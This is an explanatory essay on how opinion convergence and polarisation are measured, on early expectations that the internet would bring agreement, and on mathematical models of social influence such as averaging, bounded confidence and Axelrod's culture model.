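# Did the Internet Make Opinions Converge? The Early Expectation, the Evidence on Polarisation, and What It Implies for AI-Generated Text

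## What do convergence and polarisation of opinion mean?

The internet connected people who would otherwise never have talked to each other. Many early writers expected this contact to make opinions converge, while others, as *Echo Chambers on Social Media* recounts, warned that it would polarise them. Did opinions converge, and what does the answer imply for text written by large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and generate text in reply to prompts?

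The hopeful expectation rests on the familiar observation that people who talk to each other tend to become more alike. In 1997 the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked why, if so, all differences don't eventually disappear. *Models of Social Influence* (Flache, Mäs and colleagues, 2017) is a review of the field built around his question. But "more alike" can mean several things, and a population can become more alike in one sense while it divides in another.

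### Six people and one question

Suppose six people answer a question on a scale from −3 (strongly against) to 3 (strongly in favour). Their answers are −2, −1, 0, 0, 1 and 2, so the average is 0. The variance measures how spread out the answers are by averaging their squared distances from the average: (4 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 4) / 6 = 1.67. Its square root, 1.29, is the standard deviation (s.d.), which expresses the spread in points on the scale. DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson (1996), in *Have American's Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, call the variance the natural measure of opinion spread because it reflects how much a typical pair of respondents differ.

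Opinions converge when the differences between them shrink over time. Suppose six people hold opinions of −2, −1, 0, 0, 1 and 2 on a scale centred on 0. If each person moves halfway towards 0, the variance drops from 1.67 to 0.42. Issue polarisation can mean that opinions move towards opposite ends of the scale or that the positions of groups grow further apart. If the four people who are not at 0 each move one step outwards, opinions polarise in the first sense, and the variance rises from 1.67 to 4.33.

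The second kind is sorting, a closer match between people's opinions and their party or group. Suppose the people at −2, 0 and 2 belong to party A and those at −1, 0 and 1 to party B. Both parties average 0, and knowing someone's party gives no clue to which side they lean. Now suppose the person at 2 moves from A to B and the person at −1 moves from B to A. Party A then has people at −2, −1 and 0, party B has people at 0, 1 and 2, and the party averages are 2 points apart. Nobody has changed an answer, and the overall variance is still 1.67. Before the switch, all of that variance was within the parties, but now 1.00 of it is between them and 0.67 is within them.

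Finally, if everyone moves up by 1, the average rises from 0 to 1 and the distance between any two people stays the same.

| Case | Party A | Party B | Average | Variance | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −2, 0, 2 | −1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Sorting | −2, −1, 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 1.67 | 2 |
| Sorting, then everyone up by 1 | −1, 0, 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1.67 | 2 |
| Sorting, then everyone halfway to 0 | −1, −0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0 | 0.42 | 1 |
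| Sorting, then a step outwards | −3, −2, 0 | 0, 2, 3 | 0 | 4.33 | 3.33 |
| Two tight camps | −1, −1, −1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 2 |

The table would look the same if the two people who switched parties had instead kept their parties and swapped opinions. The political scientist Morris Fiorina describes this second possibility in *Once More Unto the Breach* (2024), where the supporters of two parties move in opposite directions and their movements largely cancel out in the total. Researchers cannot distinguish the two possibilities by comparing two surveys that each question a new sample of people.

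Political scientists disagree about whether sorting counts as polarisation. Fiorina thinks it does not, because sorting makes opinions more consistent without making them more extreme. He adds that a definition tied to parties would miss a conflict like the one over the Vietnam War, which was largely within the Democratic Party. Alan Abramowitz replied in *America's Polarized Public* (The American Interest, 2013) that sorting and polarisation are two sides of the same phenomenon. The dispute is partly about what the word "polarisation" means, but it also affects how evidence is read. A wider gap between party averages may come from sorting alone or from people moving to the extremes, and telling these apart requires looking at the spread of opinion across the whole population.

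### Camps, bundles and feelings

The last row of the table is the awkward one. Three people sit at −1, three at 1, and the middle is empty. Most people would call that a divided group, yet its variance is lower than at the start. DiMaggio and colleagues therefore keep dispersion apart from bimodality, the clustering of opinion into separate camps. For the second they use kurtosis, a measure of a distribution's shape:

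kurtosis = (average of the fourth powers of the distances from the mean) / (variance squared) − 3

Kurtosis is positive for a sharp single peak and −2 for two equal camps with nobody between them. The six original answers score about −0.96. The two camps at −1 and 1 score −2, and so would two camps at −3 and 3, although the second pair has a variance of 9. If people in the camps at −3 and 3 moved to −1 and 1, variance would fall, indicating convergence, but kurtosis would not change. *How to Quantify Polarization in Models of Opinion Dynamics* (2021) works out a similar contrast for a standard model of influence. *The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index* (2024) repeats an objection from the researchers Mouw and Sobel that kurtosis does not really measure bimodality.

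Counting extreme answers is simpler, but it is a poor measure of polarisation. If all six people answered 3, every answer would be extreme and the group would agree completely. Social psychologists call a similar case "group polarization", in which discussion leads a group to a consensus more extreme than most of its members' earlier views. By the definitions above, that is convergence plus a shift in the average.

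Real people also have opinions on more than one issue. DiMaggio and colleagues imagine a world in which everyone takes an extreme position on every issue but picks each side at random. Each issue alone would be as polarised as possible, but your opponent on abortion would be as likely as not to be your ally on taxes. Lasting camps could not form, and they expect such a world to produce gridlock rather than civil strife. They therefore add two more dimensions of polarisation, which are how closely opinions on different issues go together and how closely opinions follow group identities. Baldassarri and Gelman (2007), in *Partisans without constraint*, go further and define polarisation as a rise in the correlations between issue attitudes.

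*Understanding Polarization* (Bramson, Grim and colleagues, 2017) gives a longer list, with nine senses of "polarisation". For any two of them, one can construct a case where the first rises while the second stays the same or falls. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026), a comparison of 155 countries, likewise treats spread, bimodality and the alignment of opinions across issues as distinct quantities.

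Affective polarisation, which none of these measures captures, is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", a survey question that asks for a rating from 0 to 100 degrees, where scores above 50 are warm, scores below 50 are unfavourable, and 50 is neutral. *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) describes subtracting the score for the other party from the score for the respondent's own. Someone who rates their own party 70 and the other 40 has a gap of 30. If the second score later falls to 20, the gap grows to 50, though this person's views on policy may not have changed. Iyengar and colleagues argue that people can feel this kind of hostility without holding extreme opinions on the issues.

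The thermometer is convenient, but it is less clear what it measures. Fiorina's main complaint in *What About Affective Polarization?* (2024) is that researchers adopted it before checking that it captures only feeling. A low score might record dislike or disagreement about policy. Because giving a low score has no consequences, respondents may also use it to show support for their own party. And a Democrat asked about "Republicans" may be thinking of a neighbour or of Donald Trump. These doubts bear more on what a given score means than on whether scores have changed, though if respondents now think of different people than they used to when they answer, the trend is harder to interpret too.

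### Changing opinions without changing the spread

The row in which everyone moves up by 1 explains how a study can find that a technology changed opinions without polarising or uniting anyone. What matters for the spread is whether the technology moves different people differently. Write *x* for a person's opinion beforehand and *t* for the distance the technology moves that person. Then

new variance = Var(*x*) + 2 Cov(*x*, *t*) + Var(*t*)

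Here Cov, the covariance, is positive if people high on the scale tend to move up more than people low on it, and negative if they tend to move up less. When everyone moves by the same amount, both added terms are zero and the spread does not change, however large the move. Convergence requires a negative covariance large enough to outweigh the last term, so people at the top must tend to move down, or people at the bottom must tend to move up. If the technology moves people by varying amounts unrelated to where they began, the covariance is zero and the last term is positive, so opinions end up slightly more spread out.

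Researchers commonly report effects in units that describe only the average. One is the percentage point. At the start, two of the six people (33%) are on the favourable side of 0. After everyone moves up by 1, four of them are (67%), a rise of 33 percentage points. The other unit is the standard deviation (s.d.). If answers have an s.d. of 1.29, a move of 1 is an effect of 0.77 s.d. Dividing by the s.d. lets researchers compare results from a seven-point scale with results from a 101-point thermometer. An effect of 0.77 s.d. is a shift in the average and does not measure any change in the spread, though the name may suggest otherwise. When everyone moves halfway to 0, both units show an effect of zero, although the variance has fallen by three quarters.

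### What an experiment can establish

Suppose a survey shows that heavy users of an app feel colder towards the other party than light users do. The app may have caused this, but people who already felt that way may have been drawn to the app, or a third factor, such as interest in politics, may explain both the heavy use and the coldness. Iyengar and colleagues raise this problem about partisan news, because the most polarised people are also the most motivated to watch it. Statistical adjustment helps only with the differences that researchers measured.

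A randomised experiment avoids this difficulty. Researchers might recruit 2,000 users and toss a coin for each to decide whether that person leaves the app for a month or carries on using it. Because the assignment is random, the two groups will be alike on average in age, temperament, party and everything else, including traits nobody recorded. If their opinions differ at the end by more than chance would produce, the month away is the cause. The difference that chance produces depends on the size of the groups. With 1,000 people in each, chance typically makes the averages differ by about 0.045 s.d., and twice that would not be unusual. An experiment of this size could therefore easily detect an effect of 0.2 s.d. but would probably miss one of 0.02, so a finding of "no effect" does not rule out a small one.

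Comparing averages gives an average effect. To learn about convergence, researchers must also compare the spread of answers in the two groups, or check whether people who started on different sides moved in different directions. In many persuasion experiments, researchers have no reason to do either.

### From individuals to a society

Even a flawless experiment on individuals does not by itself show how opinion will change across a population. If people in the sorted parties from the earlier example talk only within their own party until they agree, everyone in A settles on −1 and everyone in B on 1. A researcher who studied the conversations one by one would find convergence every time, but the population as a whole would have become two camps with nobody in the middle. Flache and colleagues describe this link between small-scale influence and large-scale outcomes as complex enough that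 the result can be one nobody expected or intended.

Experimental results can differ from changes across a society for other, more mundane reasons. An experiment on a few thousand people cannot show what would happen if everyone changed at once and newspapers and parties adapted. The people who left the app still talk to friends who did not, which blurs the comparison. Effects can also cancel out. If a chatbot shifts each reader by half a point, but half asked for the case in favour and half for the case against, the average opinion need not move. And a society's opinions can change without any individual changing their mind, because older people die and younger people replace them.

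Much therefore depends on whose opinions people encounter. Contact between similar people occurs at a higher rate than contact between dissimilar people, a principle McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001) call homophily. Online, a feed algorithm also chooses and orders the posts a user sees. Either homophily or the algorithm could produce an echo chamber, a setting in which people mostly encounter views they already hold. The Reuters Institute's *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation* points out that data from a single platform cannot establish whether someone is in an echo chamber, since a person whose feed is entirely one-sided may also watch the BBC.

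## Who expected the internet to make people agree, and who doubted it?

The hope that the internet would bring people together included several separate hopes, and one could come true without the others. Contact between strangers might reduce hostility, so that people felt warmer towards other groups even if nobody changed their mind. Shared information might produce shared beliefs, which is convergence of opinion in the strict sense. Easy communication over long distances might also weaken local cultures, leaving people more alike in language and custom. Most of the writers now remembered for predicting agreement predicted less hostility, and some predicted only that people would be connected.

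### Contact, peace and harmony

The media scholar James Curran collected predictions from the 1990s in openDemocracy's *Why has the Internet changed so little?* and found a broad consensus that the internet would promote global understanding. The Republican politician Vern Ehlers, for example, expected "a community of informed, interacting, and tolerant world citizens". A prediction of tolerance implies that people would still disagree.

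In 1995, Bulashova and Cole spoke about Friends and Partners, an information service that Americans and Russians ran jointly to foster community between them. They saw potential for a "peace dividend" from better knowledge of other people and countries, according to a passage in Elon University's archive of early predictions about the internet. They relied on their own experience with people who had sought out a service for befriending foreigners, which is weak evidence about everyone else.

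Curran quotes Harley Hahn, a writer of internet guides, hoping for a world with "everybody just getting along with everyone else". Hahn's reasoning was economic and had little to do with agreement. In a 1993 interview, also in the Elon University archive, he said that trade, television and the network would make economies so dependent on one another that nobody could afford a large war, but that people would still fight with their neighbours.

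The best-known remark of this kind comes from Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of the MIT Media Lab. In his 1995 book *Being Digital* he wrote that digital technology "can be" a natural force drawing people into greater world harmony. The New York Times report, which Elon University reproduces, left out the "can" and described him as "confident" that technology would have this effect. He reasoned that children who could make friends anywhere would grow up free of many old prejudices. Elsewhere in the book, as Elon University records, he predicted "a totally new, global social fabric", a claim about connection that leaves open what the connected people would think.

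Negroponte did not expect cultures to merge. In *Being Global*, a lecture from some years later, he said that art and indigenous expression would "thrive, not be homogenized", and he also promised global understanding and peace. Frances Cairncross, a journalist at The Economist, took a similar position in *The Death of Distance* (1997). A review in Laser Focus World, *The death of distance*, lists two of her forecasts that sound like cultural convergence: ideas would travel faster to the remotest places, and English would become the default language of the electronic world. Cairncross also forecast that freer communication would increase understanding and tolerance and eventually promote peace. Yet she thought cheap production and distribution would strengthen smaller languages and cultures. An essay on the death of distance in The Independent predicted that borders would become less relevant,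 which is a much weaker claim than that the people on either side would agree.

So two of the leading enthusiasts rejected the idea that the end of distance would dissolve local cultures. The essayist Sven Birkerts, a critic of the technology, came closer to that idea. He feared that people would lose their souls to computers, but in a 1995 interview in the Elon University archive he also saw a "steady, inevitable overcoming of human provincialism". He expected this to make people more tolerant of their differences, but did not say the differences would disappear.

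### Shared information and shared beliefs

An actual theory of how communication produces agreement comes from before the web. Licklider and Taylor (1968), in *The Computer as a Communication Device*, described how it might happen in a project team. Both men had headed the US Defense Department office that planned the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. They wrote that each team member comes to a meeting with a different mental model of the project's goals, plans and progress. If two members picture the same sequence of tasks but disagree about how long one of them will take, talking will cause "convergence toward a common pattern". If their models differ in structure, at least one member has to rebuild their model before the two can understand each other.

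Licklider and Taylor thought computers would help because everyone could look at the same model on a screen and change it. They had tried an early form of this at a meeting that the engineer Doug Engelbart organised, where participants sat around six monitors and each speaker called up his own files for everyone to see. They thought the group did in two days what would normally have taken a week.

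Licklider and Taylor predicted agreement within a group working on a common task, but did not predict it for society as a whole. They expected online communities to be "not of common location, but of common interest", and thought people would be happier choosing their closest contacts by interests and goals instead of "accidents of proximity". They thought the effect on society could be good or bad, depending mainly on whether everyone got access. Later critics feared that this kind of self-selection would separate one group from another.

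In the early 1980s, D. Lawrence Kincaid and George Barnett proposed a general theory of how communication affects agreement, which they called a convergence theory of communication. They treated a culture as the distribution of beliefs and values across a population, and communication as an exchange that reduces the differences between participants. If a social system is relatively closed and its members communicate without restriction, the theory predicts that its culture will drift towards uniformity. If communication is restricted, diversity persists or increases. The analogy is with heat, which evens out in a sealed container as long as nothing inside blocks it. The theory belongs to a family of averaging models that have their own mathematics.

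Of these predictions, the convergence theory comes closest to saying that connected people will end up agreeing, but the prediction is conditional. The internet removed much of the cost of communicating over long distances, but other restrictions remained. Curran points out that only 30% of the world's population was online in 2011 and that only about 15% understood English, the nearest thing to a common language. People also took their conflicts of interest online. Stormfront, a white supremacist website, had over 52,000 active users in 2005. More generally, Curran criticises the optimists for inferring social effects from technical features such as global reach and low cost.

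### McLuhan's quarrelsome village

Many people associate the hopeful view with the "global village", a phrase from the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan. He wrote in *The Gutenberg Galaxy* (1962) that electronic interdependence "recreates the world in the image of a global village". But McLuhan's village was not friendly, and in 1967 he said that it "absolutely insures maximal disagreement on all points". Kuhns collects both quotations in *A dictionary of Marshall McLuhan's quotations*.

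McLuhan reasoned that print had made people uniform and that electronic media would undo this. In a 1969 *Playboy* interview, he argued that eccentricity survives in villages while big cities produce impersonality and sameness. He expected the new media to break nations, including the United States, into small states along regional and ethnic lines, perhaps with considerable violence, but he thought these states would eventually live in harmony. He also speculated that computers might first translate languages and then bypass them, which could bring "universal understanding and unity". He seems to have meant a shared awareness in which people could go on disagreeing, though he hardly made this precise enough to test.

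By 1977 McLuhan's tone was darker. When a television interviewer began to say that a global village ought to bring people together, McLuhan finished the thought by asking whether people like each other more the closer they get. "There's no evidence of that in any situation that we've ever heard of", he said in *Marshall McLuhan in Conversation with Mike McManus* (1977). His only evidence for the opposite was a few examples, such as Quebec separatism. But he had coined the phrase "global village", and he was among the first to doubt that it meant people would grow closer, as others assumed.

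### Similar strangers in place of varied neighbours

The economists Marshall Van Alstyne and Erik Brynjolfsson expressed this doubt as a model in *Electronic Communities* (1996), which won a best-paper award at the International Conference on Information Systems. They circulated a longer version the following year. They start from the fact that attention is limited. In May 1996 the search engine AltaVista had indexed more than 33 million articles and web pages, and they estimated that reading one month's additions would take a person more than five years of eight-hour days. People who can reach everyone online therefore still have to choose whom to contact, and the internet lets them choose on grounds other than who lives nearby.

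In the model each person, or "agent", begins with knowledge of one type, such as baking. An agent can reach *A* others, but has only *C* channels, the largest number of contacts that the agent can keep up at once. Contact gives an agent access to what the other person knows. A list of how much an agent has of each type of knowledge is that agent's knowledge profile, and the similarity of two profiles *P* and *Q* is the cosine of the angle between them:

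similarity = (*P* · *Q*) / (|*P*| |*Q*|)

The top line is the sum of the products of the two profiles' amounts for each type of knowledge, and the bottom line is the product of the profiles' lengths. If a baker has two units of knowledge about baking and one about brewing, or (2, 1), and a brewer has (1, 2), their similarity is 4/5, or 0.8. If each then swaps their unit of the other's subject for another unit of their own, the profiles become (3, 0) and (0, 3), and similarity falls to 0, although each still has three units of knowledge.

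The "index of balkanised affiliation" measures how far communities share members. Let *M*(*t*) be the number of agents with access to type *t*, and *M*(*s*, *t*) the number with access to both *s* and *t*. Then

index = 1 − average over all pairs of types of [*M*(*s*, *t*)² / (*M*(*s*) × *M*(*t*))]

If six people have access to the baking community, six to the brewing community and three to both, that pair contributes 9/36, or 0.25, to the average. The index is 0 when everyone belongs to every community and 1 when no two communities share a member.

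Proposition 1 describes the global village. If attention is unlimited and everyone can reach everyone, all profiles become identical, so every similarity is 1 and the index is 0. Under Proposition 2, going from local to global access instead makes profiles less similar and raises the index when agents have fewer channels than there are types of knowledge and prefer contacts of their own type.

Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson explain the proof as a simple game in the *Management Science* version, *Global Village or Cyber-Balkans?* (2005). Agents first connect locally. They then gain access to new people, one at a time. An agent ignores a newcomer of a different type. But when two agents of the same type meet and each still has a neighbour of another type, both drop that neighbour and connect to each other. Each swap replaces links between communities with a link within one, so the separation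 can only grow.

Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson illustrate both propositions with twelve agents, four of each of three types.

| Situation | Average similarity | Index of balkanised affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent isolated | 0.27 | 1 |
| Unlimited attention, global access | 1 | 0 |
| Limited attention, local contacts | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Limited attention, global access, preference for own type | 0.27 | 1 |

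The lower figure in the drop from 0.77 to 0.27 is easy to check. Twelve agents form 66 pairs, and 18 of those pairs are of the same type. After the change, those 18 pairs have identical profiles and the other 48 have nothing in common, so the average is 18/66, or 0.27. By these two measures, agents who can reach everyone end up exactly as divided as agents who can reach no one. The connected agents do know more about their own subject than the isolated ones, so a specialist might be very pleased with the result.

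More attention does not necessarily help. In another of their examples, agents gain 50% more channels and use them all for people of their own type, and the index does not change (Proposition 3). Even a mild preference can raise the index. With global access and two channels each, the index is 0.49 when agents are happy to talk to anyone, 0.84 when each reserves one channel for their own type, and 1 when they reserve both.

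Even people with no preference at all may have little in common. For two such agents of different types, with *C* channels and *T* equally common types, the proof gives a similarity between their expected profiles of

(2*C* + *C*²) / (2*C* + *C*² + *T*)

With 20 channels, this is 0.99 when there are three types but falls to 0.31 when there are 1,000, because 20 conversations cannot cover 1,000 subjects.

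Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson said that none of this is inevitable. If people want more variety than their neighbourhood offers, wider access lets them have it, and balkanisation falls. The outcome depends on whether people's tastes are narrower or broader than the mix of people around them. Adam Smith's butcher, brewer and baker had to mix in one town, and the internet would let each of them leave for a community of specialists. But many towns are not very mixed, because people also tend to associate with others like themselves offline. Someone who grew up where nearly everyone shared a religion and a party could hardly find a narrower circle online, and might well find a wider one.

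The model also barely covers opinion. A profile records which subjects a person has information about, so two people with identical profiles may disagree about every subject in them. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson warned that like-minded people who find each other may "further polarize their views", but their propositions are about who is in contact with whom.

Another economic model, in Rosenblat and Mobius's *Getting Closer or Drifting Apart?*, starts from the same choice between neighbours and similar strangers. It concludes that cheaper communication should reduce the separation between individuals while increasing the separation between groups. Most people talk mainly to people like themselves, but a few with contacts outside their group can link everyone through short chains of acquaintance. Whether cheaper communication has brought people closer then depends on whether one counts the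 steps between two strangers or looks at whom people talk to.

### Sunstein and the discussion experiments

In *Republic.com* (2001), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the missing explanation of how separate groups could come to hold opposed opinions. He began with the "Daily Me", Negroponte's name for a newspaper that contains only what its reader has chosen. Sunstein argued that such a newspaper would remove two things a democracy needs. Citizens should come across material they did not choose in advance, as they do when they pass a protest in the street or leaf through a general newspaper. They also need some shared experiences, or they will struggle to understand one another's concerns. Neither argument depends on personalised news making people more extreme.

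Sunstein thought the internet would make people more extreme, based on experiments about group polarization, the shift towards a more extreme consensus. The research began in 1961, when James Stoner, then a student at MIT, gave management students a set of imaginary dilemmas, such as whether an engineer should leave a secure job for a better-paid one at a new company that might fail. Each student wrote down the lowest chance of success at which he would recommend the risk. Groups then discussed the dilemmas and agreed on answers, and they generally accepted more risk than their members had on average. Later researchers found that groups became more cautious on dilemmas where their members already leaned towards caution.

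The same thing happens with political attitudes. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni reported that French students who liked President de Gaulle liked him more after discussing him, while their unfavourable view of Americans became more negative. David Myers and George Bishop (1970) grouped American high-school students by their racial attitudes. After discussion, the gap between the more and less prejudiced groups had widened.

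Sunstein gave two main explanations. In a group that leans one way, most of the arguments members can think of favour that side, so each person hears new reasons for what they already believed. People also care how they look to others, so someone who likes to be a little bolder than average will take a bolder position after finding that the average is bolder than they expected.

Whether this polarises a whole population depends on the size of the shift. When the two sorted parties from earlier each settled on their own average, −1 or 1, the overall variance fell from 1.67 to 1. If discussion instead moves them to −1.5 and 1.5, the variance rises to 2.25. The break-even point is about 1.29, so each party has to move roughly 0.3 points beyond its own average before the population's spread grows. After a smaller shift, opinions are closer together than before, both within each party and across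 the population.

In a 2005 experiment, Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie had about sixty people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups from their own city. In anonymous answers afterwards, the Boulder participants were generally more liberal than before and those from Colorado Springs more conservative. Opinions within the groups had become more alike, while the two cities had moved further apart.

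These experiments show fairly convincingly that discussion among like-minded people can make their views more extreme. They are weaker evidence about the internet, because the researchers chose who talked to whom, the conversations were short, and in most of the studies people sat in the same room. One exception is a 1990 experiment by Russell Spears, Martin Lea and Stephen Lee, in which students discussed issues by computer. Opinions shifted most towards the group's position when the students could not see one another and had been encouraged to think of themselves as group members, a combination that is common online.

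Discussion does not always have this effect. The political scientist James Fishkin organises "deliberative polls", in which a random sample of the public reads balanced briefing papers and talks in mixed groups with a moderator. Participants often change their opinions, but they do not reliably move towards the extreme that their group leaned to. Sunstein acknowledged this and attributed it to the mixed groups, the briefing papers and the moderators. His argument about the internet therefore also assumes that people online spend their time in like-minded groups, which was still largely conjecture in 2001.

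### What internet specialists thought

By the middle of the decade, specialists were divided. Elon University's *The 2004 Survey* asked 1,286 internet stakeholders about a version of Sunstein's forecast. It predicted that by 2014 most people would use the internet in a way that filtered out challenges to their political and social views, which would polarise debate and make consensus difficult or impossible. Of those surveyed, 32% agreed, 37% disagreed, 13% challenged the prediction and 18% did not answer.

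The statement combined a claim about filtering with a claim about its effects, so these figures are hard to interpret. Some of the written replies are clearer. Alexandra Samuel of Harvard thought people would spend more time with fellow partisans but also with fellow Red Sox fans and Labrador owners, and that politics would come up in the fan and dog-owner groups among people who disagreed about it. This is a good objection to Sunstein and to the simplest reading of the balkanisation model, where each agent has one type. People have many interests, and choosing narrowly on one may bring variety on another. Others replied that people had always picked newspapers that suited them.

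One anonymous respondent accepted that people would filter what they saw but doubted that filtering would polarise them. The respondent suggested that exposure to challenging views might polarise people more, especially when the mass media exaggerated those views, and that ignorance could make people more tolerant. This contradicts both the optimists and Sunstein, who assumed that encountering other views helps people agree.

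A few years later, a larger share of specialists rejected the optimistic forecast. Between December 2007 and March 2008, Janna Anderson and Lee Rainie asked internet experts for the Pew Internet & American Life Project whether social tolerance would have advanced significantly by 2020, in great part because of the internet. In the scenario, wider exposure to other people and their views had made people more tolerant, which had reduced violence, sectarian strife and hate crimes. In their report, *The Future of the Internet III* (2008), 56% of the experts disagreed and about a third agreed. The experts were not a random sample, and a person could reject the scenario without expecting the internet to do harm. But the scenario stated the idea that contact reduces hostility almost word for word, and most of these experts did not believe it.

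## What do mathematical models of social influence predict?

In the 1950s and 1960s, before Kincaid and Barnett's convergence theory, psychologists and mathematicians developed a similar idea about individual people. Their main result was that people who keep influencing one another end up with exactly the same opinion, which is a stronger claim than almost anything the internet's enthusiasts predicted. In reality people continue to disagree, and much of the later work in opinion dynamics (the study of how members of a group change one another's opinions) tries to explain why.

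### Repeated averaging

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara hold opinions of 0, 30 and 90 on a scale from 0 to 100. Ann and Cara both talk to Ben, but not to each other. In each round, everyone adopts the average of their own opinion and those of the people they talk to. Ann moves to (0 + 30) / 2 = 15, Ben to (0 + 30 + 90) / 3 = 40, and Cara to (30 + 90) / 2 = 60. After a second round they hold 27.5, 38.3 and 50. The gap between Ann and Cara halves each round, and all three opinions approach 38.6.

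The general rule is

new opinion of *i* = sum over all *j* of [*w*(*i*, *j*) × old opinion of *j*]

where *w*(*i*, *j*) is the weight that person *i* gives to person *j*, and each person's weights add up to 1. Ben gives a weight of 1/3 to everyone, including himself. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, explain how the early versions differ. John French (1956) assumed, as in this example, that each person weighs everyone they listen to equally. Frank Harary (1959) let people give their own opinion a different weight, and Morris DeGroot (1974) allowed any weights at all.

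The final opinion of 38.6 is slightly below the starting average of 40. Ben averages three opinions, while Ann and Cara average two each. With equal weights, their starting opinions count in the same proportions, 3/7 for Ben and 2/7 each for Ann and Cara. Ben has more influence because he is in the middle, even if his arguments are no better than theirs.

In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson proved that a broad class of such models always leads to complete agreement, unless the network consists of groups with no connection between them. This holds even if people influence each other less the more they disagree. *Robust Clustering in Generalized Bounded Confidence Models* (Kurahashi-Nakamura, Mäs and Lorenz, 2016) illustrates the result with 100 simulated agents whose opinions lie between 0 and 1. Each agent is linked only to agents whose initial opinions are within 0.15 of its own. Clusters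 form at first but later merge into consensus, even though no agent near one end of the scale is directly linked to any agent near the other.

Applied to the internet, this theorem supports the most hopeful forecast, since a single link between two separate communities would be enough to make them agree eventually. But agreement can take a very long time. Suppose there are two groups of 50 people in which everyone talks to everyone else in their own group, and one friendship connects the groups. Under the rule that Ann, Ben and Cara follow, the gap between the groups' opinions halves about every 900 rounds, or about every seventeen years if a round is a week.

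Abelson did not think real communities behaved like this. Field studies had found towns that stayed split into two camps over local controversies, and he wondered "what on earth one must assume" for a model to produce that. Flache and colleagues add that agreement is more common than it looks, because people stop discussing questions they agree on. This does not explain how disagreement persists on other questions.

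### Holding on to a first opinion

Friedkin and Johnsen's answer is that people never entirely let go of where they started. Their rule adds a second term:

new opinion = *a* × (weighted average of current opinions) + (1 − *a*) × first opinion

If *a* is 1, this is plain averaging. If *a* is 1/2, the first round takes Ann, Ben and Cara to 7.5, 35 and 75, and they settle at about 11.5, 34.6 and 71.5. The three final opinions average 39.2, and half of that plus half of Ben's original 30 is 34.6, so his opinion stops changing there. Ann and Cara end up 60 points apart, down from 90. Even a weak attachment to first opinions prevents full agreement. With a tenth of the weight on them, the three settle at about 30.9, 37.8 and 47.3.

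In the full model, the first opinion stands for everything about a person's situation that keeps affecting their view, such as their job or background. Friedkin and Johnsen thought the model settled an old quarrel between sociologists who studied conformity and those who studied conflict. The same rule pulls a lone dissenter towards the others when they all agree, and leaves a person wherever the balance of influence puts them when the others disagree among themselves.

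This account plausibly explains why people go on disagreeing, but not how they could come to disagree more, because an average can never lie outside the range of the opinions that go into it. It predicts that the internet would make opinions converge only partially, as new contacts pull people closer together.

### Talking only to people with something in common

In Axelrod's 1997 model, agents are more likely to influence each other the more similar they are. Agents live on a grid, and each has a list of features, such as language, religion and taste in music, with one of several possible traits for each feature. An agent picks a neighbour and interacts with a probability equal to the share of features on which the two match. If they interact, the agent copies one of the neighbour's traits that it does not yet have. Two neighbours who match on two features out of five have a 40% chance of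 interacting, which rises to 60% after one interaction. Neighbours with no traits in common do not interact.

Similar neighbours quickly become identical, and in doing so may lose what they shared with people further away. The grid ends up divided into regions whose members agree on everything with each other and share nothing with people in neighbouring regions.

The number of regions that survive depends on how likely two agents are to share a trait. With five features and five possible traits for each, the probability that two agents with random traits have nothing in common is (4/5)⁵, or 33%. With ten possible traits, the probability rises to 59%, and more regions survive. But if the number of features also doubles to ten, the probability drops back to 35%. A society with more subjects to differ on may therefore be less divided, because each subject is another chance to find common ground.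 Alexandra Samuel's remark that partisans also meet as Red Sox fans and Labrador owners follows the same logic.

The borders in Axelrod's model persist only while neighbours have nothing in common. Later modellers let agents occasionally change a trait at random, and Flache and colleagues report that this made diversity far more fragile, since one accidental match is enough to restart contact across a border. Diversity becomes more robust again if agents can cut ties to dissimilar neighbours, or if several neighbours press an agent to conform at once.

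### Ignoring distant opinions

Bounded confidence models apply a similar idea to opinions on a scale. People are influenced only by opinions close enough to their own. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara ignore anyone more than 45 points away. Ann and Ben are 30 points apart, so they meet at 15. Cara is 60 points from Ben, so she stays at 90. If the limit were 65, all neighbours would be close enough to influence each other, and all three would end at 38.6 as before.

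The two standard versions differ in who meets whom. In Guillaume Deffuant and colleagues' model (2000), agents meet in random pairs and move towards each other if their opinions are within the limit. In Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause's model (2002), every agent adopts the average of all opinions within its limit, including its own. Kurahashi-Nakamura and colleagues found that when opinions start evenly spread between 0 and 1, the Hegselmann–Krause agents form a single cluster if the limit is above about 0.23. Below that they split into several clusters, with about eight at a limit of 0.05.

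In Deffuant's version, each meeting brings two opinions closer without changing their average. The variance of the whole population can therefore only fall, even if it splits into separate camps, as in the earlier example.

These models also produce some strange results about extremists. Flache and colleagues describe simulations with a few extremists at each end who listen to almost nobody, and many moderates who listen widely. Sometimes the extremists pull the moderates to both ends, but sometimes nearly everyone drifts to the same end, even though the two groups of extremists are equally large. In later work by Hegselmann and Krause, a more intense campaign for an extreme position can win fewer converts than a milder one, because the people who hear it move towards the extreme so fast that everyone else stops listening to them, and the majority stays where it was.

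The strict limit is the weak point, because few people ignore every opinion beyond a certain distance. Kurahashi-Nakamura and colleagues therefore gave each of 1,000 agents a 0.001 chance of heeding any particular agent outside its limit. The clusters merged, and the population reached consensus even when the limits were very narrow. With 999 others to consider, an agent may still heed nearly one distant opinion in every round. But the same thing happened in a run with 100 agents, where an agent makes an exception perhaps once in ten rounds.

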